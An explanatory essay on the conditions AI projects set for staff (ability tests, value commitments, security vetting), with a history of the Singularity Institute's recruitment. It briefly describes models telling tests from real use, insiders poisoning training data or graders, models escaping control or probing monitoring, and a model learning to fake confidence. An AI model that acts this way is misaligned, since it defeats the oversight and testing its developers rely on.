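# Tests and value commitments as conditions for working on AI development projects

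## What conditions can an AI project set for those who want to join?

Some AI projects accept anyone who can do the work. Others also want to know what applicants think about the dangers of AI, whether former colleagues found them honest, or which governments they have ties to. A project can admit someone who steals a model, sabotages it, or makes an honest mistake that hurts people, but it may also turn away someone who would have caught such a mistake.

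The problem predates the present AI industry. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky set out a design for "Friendly AI", which *What is Friendly AI?* (2001) defines as an AI whose actions are, on the whole, good for humans and humanity. His publisher, the Singularity Institute, a US non-profit, also drew up criteria for the programmers who would build one. Many projects, both then and now, have aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most of the intellectual work people can do. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the system to match a well-educated adult in both the range and the level of mental skills.

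The projects with the most at stake today are frontier companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which train the most capable models. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) gives a more precise definition of a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Some frontier companies question applicants about more than technical skill.

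### Kinds of condition

Suppose thirty people are training a language model together, and a programmer asks to join. They could set roughly six kinds of conditions for her. The examples below are invented.

An AI project can use an ability test to check that applicants have the necessary technical skills. For example, it might give them three hours to find out why a training run keeps crashing.

An understanding test checks whether an applicant understands the project's theory of safety, meaning its account of what could go wrong with the system and how the design prevents it. One question might be: "Our model has passed every test we gave it. Give two reasons why it could still behave badly once the public is using it." The applicant has to be able to reproduce the reasoning but does not have to accept it, so someone who thinks the whole theory is mistaken could get full marks.

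A value commitment is agreement with the project's aims or philosophy, so the well-informed critic does not meet this condition. The group might ask her to sign a statement that she will support delaying a release until the safety tests are complete, even if a rival is about to release first. In practice, understanding and agreement can be hard to tell apart, because believers who mark an essay may mistake disagreement for confusion.

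Character vetting is an attempt to judge an applicant's honesty, motives and reliability. The project might call her last manager and ask when she last admitted a mistake that nobody else would have found. Or it might observe her for three months while she works on parts of the project where she can do little damage.

Security vetting is narrower, consisting of background checks meant to find people who might steal, leak or sabotage. A project might require a list of an applicant's employers, foreign contacts and large debts over the past ten years, and pay an investigator to verify it. Help Net Security's *Identifying risky candidates* (2025) describes the ordinary commercial version, which involves confirming an applicant's identity and qualifications, checking that the references are real, and looking through the applicant's online activity. Much of this is meant to catch impostors, such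 as the North Korean IT workers who have used fake personas to get jobs at US companies.

Finally, the project might require a licence or an oath. A licence is permission that an authority grants and can revoke. For example, an applicant might need a certificate from a national board, renewable every three years, before working on models above a certain size. An oath is a public promise, such as never to hide a known danger from the people it threatens. Unless breaking it carries a penalty, an oath relies on the applicant's conscience and reputation.

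These conditions screen out different people. A skilled spy can pass the ability test, and one who has studied the material can pass the understanding test too. A liar can easily sign a statement of values. Security vetting won't flag a loyal engineer who has no debts but is wrong about what is safe. So it makes little sense to ask whether a project should be strict before asking what it needs to guard against.

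### Who can impose them

A volunteer group has the fewest means of setting and enforcing conditions. It controls who may change the official version of the code and who can read its private discussions. It can ask applicants to write an essay and watch a newcomer's contributions for as long as it likes. But it rarely has money for investigators, and if the code is public, a refused applicant can copy it and keep developing it alone.

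A company can control its staff through salaries, contracts and locked doors. It can also hire someone without giving them access to its most sensitive systems, so it can set stricter conditions for more sensitive roles. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) recommends that AI companies tell regulators roughly how many staff and contractors hold each level of access. These levels range from only being able to put questions to an internal model to being able to reach its weights, the numbers that training has adjusted and that make up the model. A background check may be reasonable for people who can reach the weights, even if it would be absurd for those who can only ask the model questions.

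A profession can set conditions that apply across employers. Medicine and law work this way in many countries, so a doctor who loses her licence cannot simply move to another hospital.

A state can impose conditions on AI companies as well as on the people who want to join them. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Homeland Security News Wire, 2026) reports that on June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence before any foreign person, anywhere, could have access to two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended access for everyone worldwide, including its own foreign employees. Until the department lifted the controls on June 30, its order overrode any judgement the company had made about those employees when it hired them.

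### Two kinds of mistake

Any condition will admit some people who go on to do harm (false acceptances) and turn away some who would have done good work safely (false rejections). This is because what an interviewer can observe today is only loosely related to what a person will do in two years.

For a given test, admitting fewer dangerous applicants usually means refusing more harmless ones. Suppose 1,000 people apply, ten of whom would do serious harm, and a test gives everyone a score for trustworthiness. The ten tend to score lower than the rest, but the two groups overlap. With a low pass mark, the project might stop five of the ten and refuse 50 of the 990 harmless applicants. With a higher mark, it might stop eight and refuse 300. Raising the mark enough to stop one more dangerous applicant also excludes all the harmless applicants with the same score.

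A project can partly avoid this tradeoff by getting better information. A longer trial period may reduce both wrongful acceptances and wrongful refusals, though it takes more of everyone's time. The project will also find it hard to learn from its past decisions. A theft or a ruined model may reveal that it accepted the wrong person, but when it wrongly refuses someone, that person goes to work elsewhere and nobody measures what the project lost.

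Where the pass mark should sit depends on what the mistakes cost. Let p be the chance that an applicant will do harm, H the size of that harm, and B what the project gains from her if she does none. On a simple reckoning, admitting her is worthwhile when

p × H < (1 − p) × B, which is the same as p < B / (B + H).

If the possible harm is about as large as the benefit, the project should accept a candidate who is more likely to help than to do harm. If the harm is 999 times as large, it should accept her only when p, the probability that she does harm, is below one in a thousand, and it is hard to see how an interview or reference could establish that about anyone. Arguments for strict conditions therefore depend heavily on H, the size of the possible harm.

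B deserves as much attention. It should count only what the project loses by refusing her, so it is small when an equally good applicant is waiting and large when nobody else can do the job. It could be very large if she is the person who would have noticed a catastrophic flaw. In that case, the project should admit her, by the same calculation that seemed to require caution.

### Why AI might differ from ordinary hiring

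Banks and power stations cope with the risk that their staff could do damage, but some people think AI work needs further safeguards. They usually begin by pointing out that faults in an AI system are hard to find. Training sets a model's behaviour through a vast quantity of numbers, and a reviewer cannot reliably find a bad tendency in them as she might spot a faulty line in a program. Reviewers therefore have to rely on testing, which has become less dependable. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous capabilities could escape notice before release.

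The same opacity would help hide a saboteur. Delaney and colleagues describe how an insider could poison the data used to train the next generation of models, or corrupt the programs that grade those models during training. The damage could build up from one generation to the next and might be hard to detect. The insider would not have to be senior. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) cites a press account, which gives few details, of an intern who allegedly sabotaged a model's training by tampering with code.

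The scale of the possible harm also matters. California's 2025 act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Such incidents include a model giving expert-level help with a biological or nuclear weapon, or escaping its developer's control. The definition shows what size of accident legislators thought worth planning for, but it isn't evidence that one will happen. Staff also have riskier access than customers do. Companies typically use their most capable models internally for weeks or months before release, and Delaney and colleagues point out that some employees work with versions that lack the usual safety filters.

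The last difference is that much of the value is portable. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) explain in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that someone who steals a frontier model's weight file can run the model at once, with no further research. Know-how is even easier to take, because it is held in code, documents and people's heads, and some of the most valuable ideas are very compact. Experts at the workshop behind that study said that an idea as important as the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design underlying most current language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. In Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024), Andrew Grotto, a former White House cyber official, said that a thief with chip designs still needs the resources to build the hardware, while AI code can be put to new use quickly. That contrast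 is a little overstated, since Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a stolen training method is useful only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to apply it.

Knowledge can also leave a company without being stolen. Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* reports that employees often move between rival AI companies, and that OpenAI has trained its staff to be wary of friendly strangers, with one scenario set at a children's playground.

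These worries support different conditions. Fear of theft is a reason for security vetting, but not for asking about applicants' philosophy. Fear of honest mistakes favours a test of understanding. Requiring a value commitment depends on a further worry, that a capable and honest person who cares mostly about speed will cut corners that nobody else can see.

### The case for checking the work instead

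Many engineers would say that a project should vet contributions rather than the people who make them. Software teams have long protected themselves this way, accepting work from people they know little about. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give the broadest version of this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They write about controlling AI systems rather than choosing staff, but several of the tools they recommend were first used to limit what people can do. The principle of least privilege gives everyone only the access their task requires. Audits check for faults before release and at intervals afterwards, monitoring detects departures from expected behaviour, and fail-safes return a malfunctioning system to a safe state.

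Under this approach, the programmer from earlier could propose a change but could not put it into the model on her own. A second person would read it, automatic checks would run on it, a log would record it, and the team could undo it. Her opinions about the future of humanity would therefore matter less. In the terms used above, the group would stop estimating p for each applicant and lower H for all of them. Narayanan and Kapoor argue similarly about the state in a later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They argue that society can become more resilient to AI risks without measures such as restrictions on what companies may release.

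Relying on this alone has two difficulties. First, somebody has to read the changes, keep the logs and hold the passwords that override the controls, so the project still has to decide whom to trust, even if only for a few posts. Second, Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism about control depends on their stated premise that AI systems will not become meaningfully more capable than people who have AI to help them. Delaney and colleagues warn that a safety argument based on access controls and monitoring becomes much harder to sustain once models surpass people at software engineering and cybersecurity, since such models may find holes in the controls. An employee with bad intentions could use such a model.

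Their own scheme uses both approaches. It sorts the evidence about insiders into means, motive and opportunity. Vetting addresses motive, access limits and monitoring address opportunity, and means depend on how much an internal model adds to what the insider could already do. They expect no single safeguard to be enough, and say that even world-class personnel security cannot remove the risk, because foreign agents are so hard to catch. Help Net Security cautions that background checks and reference calls rarely reveal deeper risks, that one warning sign is not enough to label someone a threat, and that people's motives can change after they are hired. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five levels of protection for AI know-how, and only the top two involve vetting to government standards, alongside isolated facilities and restrictions on researchers' travel. They doubt that companies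 could manage all of it without a government's help.

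## What did the Singularity Institute ask of its programmers?

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) is the earliest well-documented case of an AI project that aimed to judge its programmers' characters and convictions as well as their skill. Yudkowsky founded it in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, its official mission in those years was to create a Friendly AI that could improve itself.

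### A few people and a self-improving program

The institute hoped to get there by writing a "seed AI". LessWrong's *Seed AI*, a wiki entry on the forum Yudkowsky started in 2009, defines this as an AGI that repeatedly rewrites its own source code without human help. The first version might not be very intelligent, but it would write a slightly better version of itself, which would do the same, until the program matched or surpassed human intelligence. The outcome would then depend on the starting conditions, which the programmers would set.

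This gives the programmers an unusual amount of responsibility. In most software, a mistake does damage until somebody finds and corrects it. A seed AI could carry a mistake about its goals into every later version, and by the time anyone noticed, it might be a better programmer than the people trying to repair it. In the formula for admitting an applicant, H is therefore about as large as it can be.

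The design also kept the number of programmers small. Yudkowsky published *The Plan to Singularity* in January 2000, before the institute existed, and soon marked large parts of it obsolete. He explained in a note that a seed AI might need fewer resources than he had thought, and that the institute intended to have a private research team build one instead of running an open-source project. Few outsiders would therefore read the code.

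For years the institute had almost nobody to put in those posts. It launched a programming language called Flare in 2001 to help with the work and cancelled it in 2003. In April 2003, according to Timelines, Yudkowsky told a mailing list that the institute needed "extremely bright programmers" and that he hoped to attract them by writing a book about rationality. The book probably became the Sequences, the long series of essays he finished in 2009. Many people liked the idea of the job. Justin Corwin (2005), in *Fwd: Introduction TRANSPLANTED from seedaiwannabees*, forwarded a technical discussion from a mailing list whose name suggests that its members wanted to work on seed AI.

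### The page that put people off

Yudkowsky described the people he wanted in a wiki page from the early 2000s, "So You Want To Be A Seed AI Programmer". According to LessWrong users who discussed it in 2009, the page had a long explanation of how the programmers would have to be so good that the best in the world might fall short, followed by a remark that the team would probably end up working in Java, an ordinary commercial programming language. One reader could not tell whether this was a joke. In a separate discussion, another user remembered its message as "anyone with an IQ below 9,000 should just send the institute money", but admitted that the number was made up and that the page might not have mentioned IQ at all.

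The 2009 discussion started with a recruitment post, Anna Salamon's *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis* (2009). It invited readers to come and work with the institute in the San Francisco Bay Area, where 15 LessWrong users had spent the summer in a shared house. Salamon wrote that more than one brilliant, capable person had never got in touch because they doubted they were good enough. She asked such people to write anyway and let the institute decide whether to reject them, because reading an extra application takes little effort, while losing a capable applicant is a large loss.

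Two users, Kaj Sotala and a commenter called komponisto, thought one cause was the seed AI programmer page, which both said had put them off. One commenter in the thread complained that it "smacked of 'only the cool kids can play with us'", but allowed that Yudkowsky, unlike most readers, was always running into people who thought Friendly AI would be easy. They seem to me to have identified a common failing in job descriptions for dangerous work. People with a realistic idea of the difficulty are more likely to take to heart a warning meant for the overconfident.

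Yudkowsky replied that the page described only the final programming team and needed updating. Its requirements for those future jobs had been discouraging people from existing ones. It is impossible to say how many, since anyone the page had driven away completely would not have been on LessWrong to report it.

The fellowship asked for much less. Salamon's call listed "cognitive diversity" among the traits it welcomed, and a fellow reported in the thread that nobody had to agree with the institute's beliefs, though applicants did need a serious interest in reducing the risk. The institute could be less strict because fellows worked on what the call described as non-dangerous aspects of the foundations of AI, or wrote papers and edited a wiki. *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute* (2010) also offered only short stays, of between a week and three months.

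Low pay helped determine who worked for the institute. The institute paid for flights, food and a room but gave no salary, and one reader with a job said a month without pay would be hard to manage. When the institute later advertised a post at about $36,000 a year, a critic complained that pay so far below the market rate could only be meant for true believers. Through low pay, an organisation can in effect require a value commitment without writing one down.

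### Reading as an entrance exam

One commenter in the 2009 thread asked why the institute was recruiting from an amateur forum when it could approach people at Google, Intel or IBM. Yudkowsky answered that nobody could write a job advert for the skills he needed, and that LessWrong was probably as close as one could get. He also thought that an intelligent person who read the site's essays from start to finish could dismiss the existing AGI projects.

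This is a flawed test of understanding, because a reader who finished the essays and still thought one of those projects promising would, by Yudkowsky's standard, have misunderstood the essays. Yudkowsky dismissed Ben Goertzel's work, among others', although Goertzel was then the institute's director of research and its grant had helped start his open-source project, OpenCog. Goertzel later argued for open development in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012).

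Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early design for digital money, raised a subtler problem in the same thread. Yudkowsky had published only an outline of his theory of how an AI should make decisions, and supporters said that a competent reader could reconstruct the rest. Dai argued that if the theory had a flaw, readers would get stuck without knowing whether the fault was in the theory or in themselves. They would have no way to convince Yudkowsky of the flaw, and most would give up. Dai wanted descriptions detailed enough for readers to find the mistakes, and any fair test of understanding needs the same level of detail.

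The theory can also change. Yudkowsky later wrote on his website that he no longer considered the ideas in his 2002 essay on the organisation of intelligence useful for building an AI from scratch. If the institute had tested recruits on those ideas in 2002, candidates who objected to them might have lost marks.

### Muehlhauser's six criteria

By February 2011 the institute was still not programming a seed AI. When GiveWell (2011), a charity evaluator, asked the institute's staff to list everything they were doing, they mentioned a plan for an expert panel on subjects such as nutrition, and two books on rationality that Yudkowsky was writing. Yudkowsky told an interviewer that after the books he would need at least a year to study mathematics, and would then work out how a self-modifying system should make decisions before the institute built the AI.

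In *Building toward a Friendly AI team* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser, who had become executive director in November 2011, returned to the question of who should build Friendly AI. He did not think it was obvious that the institute should host a team to do this, but he argued that preparing for one was worthwhile because it would make the institute better run and bring more able, trustworthy people into work on AI risk. He called the people he had in mind "superhero mathematicians" and gave six main criteria for them.

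| What a member should be | Why |
|---|---|
| Highly intelligent, with mathematical skill at about the level of an International Mathematical Olympiad medallist | The team would have to create a lot of new mathematics |
| Trustworthy | Most of the work would be on the design of AI systems, and could become more dangerous if it reached people less concerned with safety |
| Altruistic | The fate of humanity might be in their hands |
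| Hard-working and determined | The problem is very difficult |
| Deeply committed to reducing AI risk | A hedge fund or Google might otherwise lure them away, along with what they knew |
| Unusually rational | To avoid philosophical confusion, and to help the group work well and hold together |

Only the first of these criteria resembles an ordinary ability test. The fifth is a value commitment, and most of the others concern character. Muehlhauser recognised that the number of people on Earth who met them all might be very close to zero, because each criterion rules out some people who meet the others. He singled out commitment to reducing AI risk as the criterion that narrowed the pool most.

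He proposed training people. He thought mathematical ability was the hardest of the six qualities to change, so the institute would start by finding people who already had it. It would teach them about AI risk and rationality, then concentrate on the few who became deeply committed to both. From those it would select the most altruistic, trustworthy, hard-working and determined, try them out for three months, and keep the best.

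Because of the order of the steps, someone who learned all the arguments about AI risk and found them weak would drop out at the third step, before anyone had considered whether they were honest or careful. Only people persuaded by the institute's own teaching would reach the trial. This is a sensible way to find colleagues who will stay, but it makes it harder for the institute to find out whether its teaching is wrong.

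### How much conviction should a project want?

Dai made a version of this objection in the replies. A highly rational person, he wrote, would be very uncertain about morality, and so might not look especially altruistic. Such a person would probably decide that reducing AI risk was the best thing to work on, but would stay ready to change their mind if new evidence or a better theory came along. They would meet the sixth criterion but might fail the fifth. Dai would take the more rational candidate over the more altruistic one if he had to choose.

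The commenter steven0461 doubted that moral uncertainty would make much practical difference. Most people could help others a great deal with little sacrifice, steven0461 argued, so anyone who gave altruism even a moderate chance of being right ought to behave more generously than a typical mathematician does. Dai answered that he was not a random member of humanity and might share more values with a less altruistic candidate. steven0461 conceded that altruism was not certain to be an advantage.

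They did not settle the question of commitment, where Dai's point is harder to answer. Muehlhauser wanted committed people mainly so that they would not leave with dangerous knowledge. A project can pursue that aim through confidentiality agreements, better pay or limits on what each person learns, none of which requires anyone to be certain that the cause is right. A less friendly commenter noticed that the list included devotion to reducing AI risk but not to finding out whether the institute's beliefs about AI were true.

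Dai also asked how the team would catch Yudkowsky's mistakes, since the plan seemed to involve one philosophical thinker of his type surrounded by mathematicians. He thought that failing to find a second such person was reason enough not to build the team. He would have looked for someone who strongly suspected that every idea has flaws. Muehlhauser thanked him and said he was writing a follow-up that would incorporate Dai's points.

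### Medals as a measure of ability

The olympiad criterion drew the most replies. One commenter had won a medal at an international science olympiad after handing in the first-round homework unfinished and barely on time, and now thought the questions had been quite easy. Two of the commenter's former teammates said they were studying medicine to make money. The commenter estimated that there were fewer than 500 medallists a year, too few to find people among them who were also altruistic and committed to the cause. A gold medallist in mathematics reported having hardly used those skills since university.

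Others pointed out that contests and research require different abilities. Competitors usually have hours to solve problems designed to have solutions, while the institute needed people to work for years on questions that nobody had properly stated. One commenter quoted a winner of the Fields Medal, among the highest honours in mathematics, who compared contests to spelling bees, saying that good spelling has some connection with good writing but some fine writers are not good spellers. A young mathematician added that new theories need a few inventive people and many more who can develop their ideas, so the institute could save money by accepting average mathematicians who met the other criteria.

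Muehlhauser replied that he had written "medal-winning level" and did not mean that candidates needed a medal. Paul Christiano, a research associate of the institute and a silver medallist, gave the fullest defence. He agreed that most people at that level have no medal and that some medallists are below it. But he thought contests produced far fewer false positives than almost any other external sign of talent, at least until people begin research careers. Several commenters agreed that past research would be better evidence, but few teenagers have done any, and supervisors often plan the research that students do.

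So the medals were a reasonable way to find some clever young people but a bad way to rule anyone out. They also brought back the problem from 2009. One commenter doubted that the institute should ask people to write in if they had done well in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates, because many high scorers put their results down to luck. The commenter suggested that the institute instead collect details from everyone interested and compare them itself.

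### Trust, secrecy and Google

The meaning of "trustworthy" was unclear. Dai wondered whether it was something like psychological stability. Another commenter took it to mean loyalty, so that a member couldn't be bribed to take the institute's ideas to another project. A third thought it should be part of commitment to reducing AI risk, since the institute would surely prefer someone who would lie to keep the risk low over someone who would tell the truth whatever the consequences. An interviewer looking for honesty and one looking for loyalty could disagree about whether to accept a candidate who would lie for that reason.

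Trustworthiness, however defined, may depend on the situation. One commenter argued that people evolved to follow conditional rules, cooperating in some circumstances and not in others, so their good behaviour under one set of conditions may be very poor evidence of how they will behave under another. This is a problem for a three-month trial, because the institute would have watched candidates while they had little power and every reason to impress, in order to predict what they would do with a great deal of power and no one supervising them. Another commenter suggested studying people who had held government security clearances and then moved to private jobs, a comparable group, to see how often they misused the secrets they had learned.

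The institute had already experienced a more ordinary breach of trust. Timelines records that two former employees stole $118,803 from it in 2009, and that an intern, Amy Willey Labenz, uncovered the theft. The institute made her its chief compliance officer. There is no record of how it had chosen the two employees, so the episode is weak evidence about vetting, but it is a fair example of checking the work. Muehlhauser's post lists a professional bookkeeper and better accounting among the improvements under way.

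One reader thought it naive to treat a member's move to Google as a loss, because the former member could warn the institute if Google discovered something that undermined the institute's work, and warn Google if it was about to do something dangerous. This is a good objection when the danger comes from a rival's ignorance. It is weaker for the designs that Muehlhauser wanted to keep secret, since the former member would take knowledge of those designs to Google too.

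Secrecy caused problems of its own. A commenter argued that other AGI researchers would find it easier to dismiss the institute's warnings once it became their competitor. Another imagined a donor asking who was on the team, then backing away on hearing that the institute was training high-school students because it could not find researchers it trusted, and that their progress was confidential. A more constructive suggestion was to give outsiders problems that were safe to publish and invite those who did best to work on the dangerous ones. The institute could then have judged people by their work before trusting them with anything, without needing to ask what they believed.

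### What became of the team

The institute never assembled the team. In January 2013 it renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, and in April Muehlhauser announced that it would do less public outreach and more mathematical research on Friendly AI. The mission statement that Timelines quotes for 2013 to 2015 lists creating a smarter-than-human system last of four aims, to be done only "as necessary".

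Recruitment became more open for a while. In an October 2013 discussion, recorded in Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky planned to describe the open problems in Friendly AI as quickly as possible, perhaps with a first draft on Facebook. His colleagues were organising workshops and looking for technical people who might attend. Nate Soares attended one that December while working at Google, a company to which the institute had worried about losing people. MIRI announced him as a new staff member the following March, and in 2015 he succeeded Muehlhauser as executive director.

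MIRI kept some of the 2012 plan's method, bringing in mathematically able people, teaching them and hiring a few. It also went back to secrecy, announcing in November 2018 that it would keep most of its new research private by default, although it let Edward Kmett, a well-known programmer it had just hired, go on working in the open. Two years later it reported slow progress on the research directions it had begun in 2017 and said it needed to change course. In September 2021 an editor marked the AI Alignment Forum's *Seed AI* entry as out of date because it still described the institute as trying to build a seed AI.

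By May 2022, other organisations were training the most capable systems. That month Yudkowsky published "Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects", another set of requirements, this time for whole projects.

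## What are the arguments for and against strict conditions?

The Singularity Institute wanted a small team whose members understood its theory, shared its aims and would not leave with its ideas. Other projects could defend the same demands, mostly with arguments that appeared on mailing lists and in online essays between 2001 and 2013. AI systems could do very little then, so the people arguing had almost no experience to draw on. Research on teams outside AI now provides some evidence, but it is limited.

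### Does everyone need to understand the whole design?

In most software, a programmer can write one part while knowing very little about the others. She needs to know what her part will receive from them and what it should send back, a boundary that programmers call an interface. Some people think advanced AI is different:

1. A mistake in one part of an AI can make the whole system unsafe.
2. The parts depend on each other so heavily that nobody can avoid such mistakes by knowing only the interfaces.
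3. So a project should admit only people who understand the whole design, including the theory of what makes it safe.

In July 2001 a mailing-list member who signed as Reason suggested that a team could finish most of a high-level design, then divide the project into pieces small enough for people to code. Yudkowsky (2001), in *question for the singularity institute people*, replied that coding a mind would demand deep understanding and continuous creativity from everyone on the team, and that the problem would expand as they worked on it. But he allowed that if the team could isolate and clearly define a piece, a loosely attached programmer could write it, perhaps a part-time volunteer.

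He later made a stronger claim about safety. In a comment under his essay *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he told Shane Legg, an AI researcher who went on to co-found DeepMind, that "'Do the right thing' is not a module, it is the AI." On this view, nobody can build a capable system first and add good behaviour afterwards.

Michael Wilson, a British software engineer, had made a similar claim about design work in 2005. He had tried to design an AGI with other people and found that this failed for anything complicated, at least while the field was so young. He expected the first AGI to come from one "mad genius" architect, possibly with a team who followed instructions and built the supporting systems. But if the team can follow the architect's instructions without understanding the theory, his claim supports strict conditions only for the architect.

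Corwin forwarded Wilson's message to SL4, a larger mailing list, with a reply. He could not think of anyone who had both invented an important theory and designed a complex finished system alone. He gave the example of Google, which looked like the simple idea of two graduate students, although other people had designed its computer clusters, its file system and the software that made its answers fast. The founders may have seen the need for these systems, but the systems shaped the company in ways the founders had not planned. Corwin accepted that AI was more interconnected than most software, but he still thought one person working alone was too likely to make conceptual mistakes or get stuck on a favourite theory.

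Google shows that a large system can have many designers, but not that they could safely ignore each other's work, and a bad search result usually does little harm. Frontier companies have since divided the work of building language models among many people, so Wilson's doubts about big teams look wrong as far as capability goes.

Safety may be harder to divide. Suppose an engineer writes the program that grades a model's answers during training and has it give high marks to confident answers because they read better. The model may learn to sound confident when it is uncertain, even when the safety team tests it. She could make this mistake while meeting every requirement of her interface. The argument is therefore good for jobs like hers but weak for jobs such as maintaining the computers' cooling system.

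### What leavers take with them

Muehlhauser wanted committed members because rivals might lure away uncommitted ones. His argument assumes that someone who has worked at the centre of a project can rebuild much of it elsewhere, and that no employer can make her forget what she knows. If both assumptions are true, the project should choose people who will not want to leave, or who will keep quiet if they do.

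It is hard to protect a secret that many people know by vetting alone, so the obvious answer is to tell fewer people. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each person who knows the whole design has a 2% chance of eventually taking it to a careless rival, independently of the others. With 100 such people, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. If better vetting halves the risk from each person, the chance falls to 63%. If the project instead tells only ten people and vets them no better than before, it falls to 18%.

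This answer conflicts with the argument about interfaces. If everyone has to understand the whole design, the project can't hide most of it from most members, and each member can do more damage by leaving. Together, the two arguments favour a tiny and very carefully chosen team, which is what the institute had in mind. A project that can divide its work can protect many of its secrets by restricting access to files.

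Goertzel and Pitt observed that the public already had open access to knowledge about many dangerous technologies, and that terrorist groups made little use of it because the people who join them can rarely turn published science into working machines. This offers some reassurance about a leaked document, but much less about a former member, who has the skill as well as the knowledge. It is also less reassuring about documents if AI models can supply the missing skill.

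Commitment may not keep people from leaving. Goertzel and Pitt list internal disagreements, power and reward among the reasons members of elite groups defect. An engineer who cares deeply about the project's aim has more reason than a contented employee to quit when she thinks the leaders have betrayed it. She may also feel obliged to continue the work elsewhere.

### Drift and commercial pressure

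A project's aims can change without anybody deciding to change them. A company might delay its first release for six weeks of safety tests, allow four weeks for the next because a rival is close, and treat the tests as a formality by the fifth. Staff notice this before outsiders do, but those who object may lose a promotion or their job, and people who came for the salary have little reason to take that risk. If the company had hired people who shared its original aim, more of them would object, perhaps early enough to prevent the change.

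In a 2013 conversation that Open Philanthropy recorded, Yudkowsky said he had never had much hope of approaching a random AGI project that was about to destroy the world and showing its developers how to make their AI safe. He thought the developers would need to have been far more concerned about safety from the beginning than anyone he saw in the field.

But people can share a project's aim and still not know when the project has abandoned it. Someone who wants AI to benefit humanity could argue for delaying a release, or for releasing early because the revenue will pay for safety research. She may accept the second argument more readily than someone who works only for the money, because she already thinks the world will be better off if her project wins. Objectors also need some power. Staff at AI companies have protested, resigned and signed open letters, with uneven results. To guard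 against drifting from its aim, a project might do better to write down a specific rule, such as six weeks of testing before any release, and let someone outside its management enforce it.

Money is a likely cause of drift, which is another argument for asking about values. Investors and customers want something they can use soon. Engineers chosen only for their skill will build it, and as their number grows, the people who care about safety lose influence. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Conservative Estimation of the Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, described how this pressure affects a researcher's thinking. Replying to Corwin, who had been explaining what hypothetical investors would want to know about AI research, he wrote that a researcher's attention shifts towards whatever questions people keep asking, even the wrong ones. Someone who has to explain every month how her work will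 make money will start to choose her work with that in mind.

He also said he struggled with this bias himself, and few people were more committed to the cause. If it affects even him, a project protects itself more by changing who gets to ask the questions, for example by finding funders who don't expect a return, than by hiring believers. The worry about numbers is harder to answer. If ten people who care about safety hire ninety who have never thought about it, the ninety will set most of the project's habits and will soon be interviewing new hires.

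### Distrust of self-appointed elites

The first argument against strict conditions concerns the people who would choose the participants. Goertzel and Pitt compared a closed approach, in which a select group works in secret, with an open one modeled on the Linux operating system, whose code anyone can read. Members of the select group might be chosen for "moral uprightness" as well as brilliance. Goertzel and Pitt, who were developing OpenCog in the open, gave three reasons for preferring the open approach.

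Their first reason is a strong scepticism about self-appointed elites who claim to know what is best for everyone, "even if they are genuine saints". They also expected that more people reading the code would find more flaws, citing a maxim of open-source programmers: "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." A closed project loses this criticism of its code, and it also prevents outside theorists from finding specific faults in its design. Finally, they doubted that a closed group would stay as its founders intended. Somebody might subvert the leadership, an outside power might take the project by force, or a member might defect. They thought nobody should take a group's confidence that it is immune to these risks very seriously.

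They conceded that terrorists or other hostile people could copy an open project and turn it into something terribly destructive. They thought it impossible to weigh that danger rigorously against the benefits of openness, because nobody understands how open knowledge about dangerous technology affects society. They called their preference for openness an intuition and said that neither approach was a panacea.

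A project could put all its code online and still allow only twelve carefully vetted people to alter the official version. It would keep its many readers and lose only the contributions of the people it excluded. This is a gap in the argument that strict conditions leave fewer eyeballs to find bugs. Extra readers also help far less with a trained model than with ordinary code, because a thousand people looking at the model's weights may learn no more than one.

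The objection based on distrust of elites is stronger. In the same paper, Goertzel and Pitt remark that people who hold great power without oversight often abuse it. They were warning against giving an AI human motives, but the remark applies just as well to a small team that controls one. Careful selection doesn't remove this danger, since the selectors need oversight too. Outside audits would answer much of the objection, though the elite would have to let the auditors see its secrets.

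### Do like-minded people miss the same mistakes?

A team chosen for agreement could share a blind spot without knowing it. Suppose each reviewer of a design has a 30% chance of catching a given flaw. If five reviewers work independently, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.7^5, or about 17%, and it quickly approaches zero as more reviewers are added. But if they all learned their trade from the same essays, which leave them blind to one flaw in five, the chance that all five miss a flaw rises to about 33%, and it never falls below 20% however many similar people the project adds.

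The argument against choosing people for their agreement assumes that people who agree about a philosophy tend to make the same technical mistakes, and that outsiders would catch some of those mistakes. The arithmetic shows what follows if both assumptions are true, but psychologists have found mixed evidence for them.

*Information elaboration and epistemic effects of diversity* describes an experiment in which Levine and colleagues randomly assigned people in Southeast Asia and North America to trade in ethnically uniform or ethnically mixed artificial markets. Everyone received all the information they needed to work out what the goods were worth. Group members sat together briefly before trading, so they knew who was in their market, but they could not see or talk to one another while trading. According to *Hidden figures*, prices in the mixed markets fitted the true values 58% better.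 In the uniform markets, even people who were good at pricing tended to buy and sell above true value.

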